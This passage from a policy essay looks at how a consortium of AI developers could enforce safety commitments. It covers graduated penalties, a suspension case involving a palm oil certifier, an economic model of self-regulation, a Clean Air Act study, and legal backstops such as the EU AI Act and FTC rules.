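Ostrom found that long-lasting groups usually start with mild penalties and increase them for serious or repeated violations. In some Japanese villages, for example, guards who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand cash and sake on the spot. Ostrom thought a small first penalty could be enough because it reminds the offender, and reassures everyone else, that someone is checking. Starting small also avoids harsh punishment for honest mistakes, which an AI developer with hundreds of test environments will surely make.

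For the open route to the internet, a ladder might look like this. The times are only suggestions.

| Step | What happens | When to use it | Time before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private notice | The checker describes the breach and asks for an explanation | The first open route | 14 days |
| 2. Deadline | The consortium sets a date for the repair and repeats the check | No convincing reply | 30 days |
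| 3. Published finding | A public register names the company and the broken commitment | The route is still open | 60 days |
| 4. Demotion | The company loses its vote and committee seats, and pays for extra checks | Still no repair, or another open route from the same cause | 90 days |
| 5. Suspension | The company can't use the consortium's badge or claim to be in good standing | It refuses the extra checks | 180 days |
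| 6. Expulsion | The company leaves and needs a full entry examination to return | It still refuses | None |

Demotion should never move a frontier developer into a tier with fewer checks. A suspended company should also keep receiving urgent safety warnings. If it didn't know about a new jailbreak, its customers, who didn't break any commitment, would bear much of the risk.

The second step can also put some social pressure on members if their chief executives see each other's overdue repairs, as they do in nuclear power. But a group of 120 members would have to rely more on the published finding.

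Going through every step before expelling a company would take 374 days. A company that makes four major releases a year could release four models in that time. The step-by-step process therefore suits missing approvals and late reports much better than a dangerous release. A company that falsifies test records or releases a model without a critical test should start at suspension. Even immediate suspension may do little to prevent a release unless someone outside the consortium can stop the company.

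The members should agree on these steps before anyone breaks a rule, and an independent panel should apply them. Otherwise every case will begin with the company and its competitors arguing over whether it deserves a penalty at all.

### When the largest member breaks its promise

Expulsion is a much weaker threat against a company that the consortium needs. Suppose six frontier developers each pay $1 million a year and every other member pays the $13,000 from the earlier example. Expelling one frontier developer would cost the consortium 17% of its income if it had six members, 16% if it had twenty and 13% if it had 120. Expelling a small member from the 120-member consortium would cost it less than 0.2%.

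If a consortium expelled a frontier developer, it would lose revenue, and its checkers could no longer see inside the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Its researchers would also stop hearing about attacks on that company's models. A standard that the industry leader ignores carries less weight with customers and governments. The company might lose only a membership badge, since its customers already know its name. These considerations may partly explain why Responsible Care expelled no one in its first decade.

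If the group expels a small company for something it tolerates in a large one, small members will reasonably conclude that the rules apply only to them. Suspending a large member is usually better than expelling it, because suspension removes the reputational benefits of membership while allowing inspections to continue. The multi-year agreements on funding and access that Nguyen and colleagues suggest would also help, because a company would gain less by threatening to leave.

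### How palm oil buyers enforced a suspension

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil certifies plantations that meet its environmental and social standards. Its members include growers, traders, food manufacturers, banks and environmental groups. IOI, a large Malaysian palm oil company, was a founding member.

In April 2015 Aidenvironment, a Dutch research group, complained that IOI's subsidiaries in Indonesian Borneo had cleared rainforest and planted on peat without following the rules. The Roundtable took almost a year to decide, then suspended IOI's certification from 1 April 2016, so IOI could no longer sell its palm oil as certified.

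The buyers reacted much faster, and within weeks companies including Unilever, Mars and Kellogg said they would stop buying from IOI. IOI's share price fell. In May, IOI sued the Roundtable in Switzerland, but it dropped the case in June and worked on a plan to repair the damage. The Roundtable lifted the suspension in August, after about four months. Greenpeace thought IOI had not changed enough and blocked the company's refinery in Rotterdam in September.

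The suspension worked because many buyers had promised their own customers that their products didn't destroy forests. They could also find another supplier fairly easily, as one company's palm oil is much like another's. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model would find it harder to switch, and only a few other companies could offer an equally capable model.

A big mixed consortium has an advantage here because it can include developers' customers. If banks, hospitals and government departments required developers to stay in good standing with the consortium as a condition of their contracts, suspension would immediately put a developer's revenue at risk. Each customer would have to decide this for itself, because an agreement among them to stop buying from a suspended developer could be treated as a boycott under competition law.

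### What members choose when nobody oversees them

Buyers can punish only what a group chooses to find and disclose. Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled that choice in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). They had organisations of stockbrokers in mind, and their argument goes like this:

1. A customer hires a broker but can't see how well the investment has done. The broker could report a poor result and keep the difference.
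2. The brokers' organisation decides how often to investigate and how to punish cheats. It wants its members to earn as much as possible.
3. Brokers compete for customers under those rules.
4. Customers know that a badly paid broker will cheat, so they agree to pay enough to make honesty worthwhile. They have to pay more when investigations are rare.
5. Competition can't remove this extra profit, because customers don't trust a broker who offers to work for less. The organisation therefore investigates less than customers would like.
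6. If the government can also investigate, the organisation does just enough to make the government stay out.

Suppose, for example, that a good investment brings in $100 that the broker could hide, and that a broker who is caught must return it but pays no other penalty. If the organisation investigates 90% of cases, cheating earns $10 on average, so a broker must earn at least $10 by being honest to have no reason to cheat. If it investigates 60%, the broker must earn at least $40. If customers leave when the fee exceeds $40, the organisation will choose 60%.

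Now suppose the government would start its own investigations if the rate fell below 80%. The organisation raises its rate to 80%, the fee falls to $20, and the government never has to investigate anyone. A regulator that brings no cases may therefore be doing its job. But if the government would step in only below 50%, its threat changes nothing, because the organisation would have chosen 60% anyway.

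The model leaves out some things that might restrain an AI consortium. Many employees care about safety, members share the damage from an accident, and a board with a public majority might not aim to maximise profits. But brokers' customers can leave if enforcement becomes too lax, while people harmed by an AI accident may never have been the developer's customers.

### What happened under the Clean Air Act

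Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested a related idea with real companies in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that looked for and reported their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities followed through on that commitment.

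Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The second result can be reconciled with the brokers' model, where the threat of government action makes the organisation stricter, because the effect of pressure depends on when it is applied. Regular inspections discourage companies from breaking their promises later, whereas a threat just before signing can persuade a company to make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. The study is observational, so the facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been more conscientious from the start. Even so, the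 signatures of companies that hope to avoid regulation are weak evidence of what they will do once the pressure eases.

The result about poor compliers is bad news for a consortium that hopes to reform its worst members. It suggests that a developer with a bad record needs more inspections after it joins, even if it promises to improve.

### The backstops that exist for AI

A legal backstop is a law that lets a public authority act when the group does not. The strongest one for AI companies is in the European Union. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever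 is higher.

The developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties overlap with many consortium commitments, and the Commission can investigate on its own, as the government does in the brokers' model. But it enforces the Act, not the consortium's rules. A promise about an unreleased model in a closed test environment may be hard to enforce under a law that mainly concerns models on the European market. Models already on that market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

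In the United States, the laws a consortium can fall back on depend partly on the state. California already holds large developers to the safety policies they publish. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, at least a year after the White House Accord's auditors begin work. Until then, a consortium can't rely on the Illinois requirement if a member dismisses its auditor.

Federal law also prohibits deceptive claims. Ferguson said in August that the FTC's AI enforcement had focused on companies that promised more in their marketing than their products delivered. A developer that advertises "we test every model for biological risks before release" could be breaking this law if its records show that it skipped a model, as could a suspended member that keeps the consortium's badge on its website. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, provided that they are public and specific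 enough to be false. A claim like "we take safety seriously" would be very hard to disprove. Companies might respond by publishing vaguer promises, so the consortium should write the public wording itself.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress pass legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI systems, and the pace of frontier development. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a defined danger level would also solve most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

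A weak federal law could do the opposite if it overrode stricter state laws. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption of this kind. If Congress overrode Illinois's law before 2028, the law's audit requirement would end before any audit took place.
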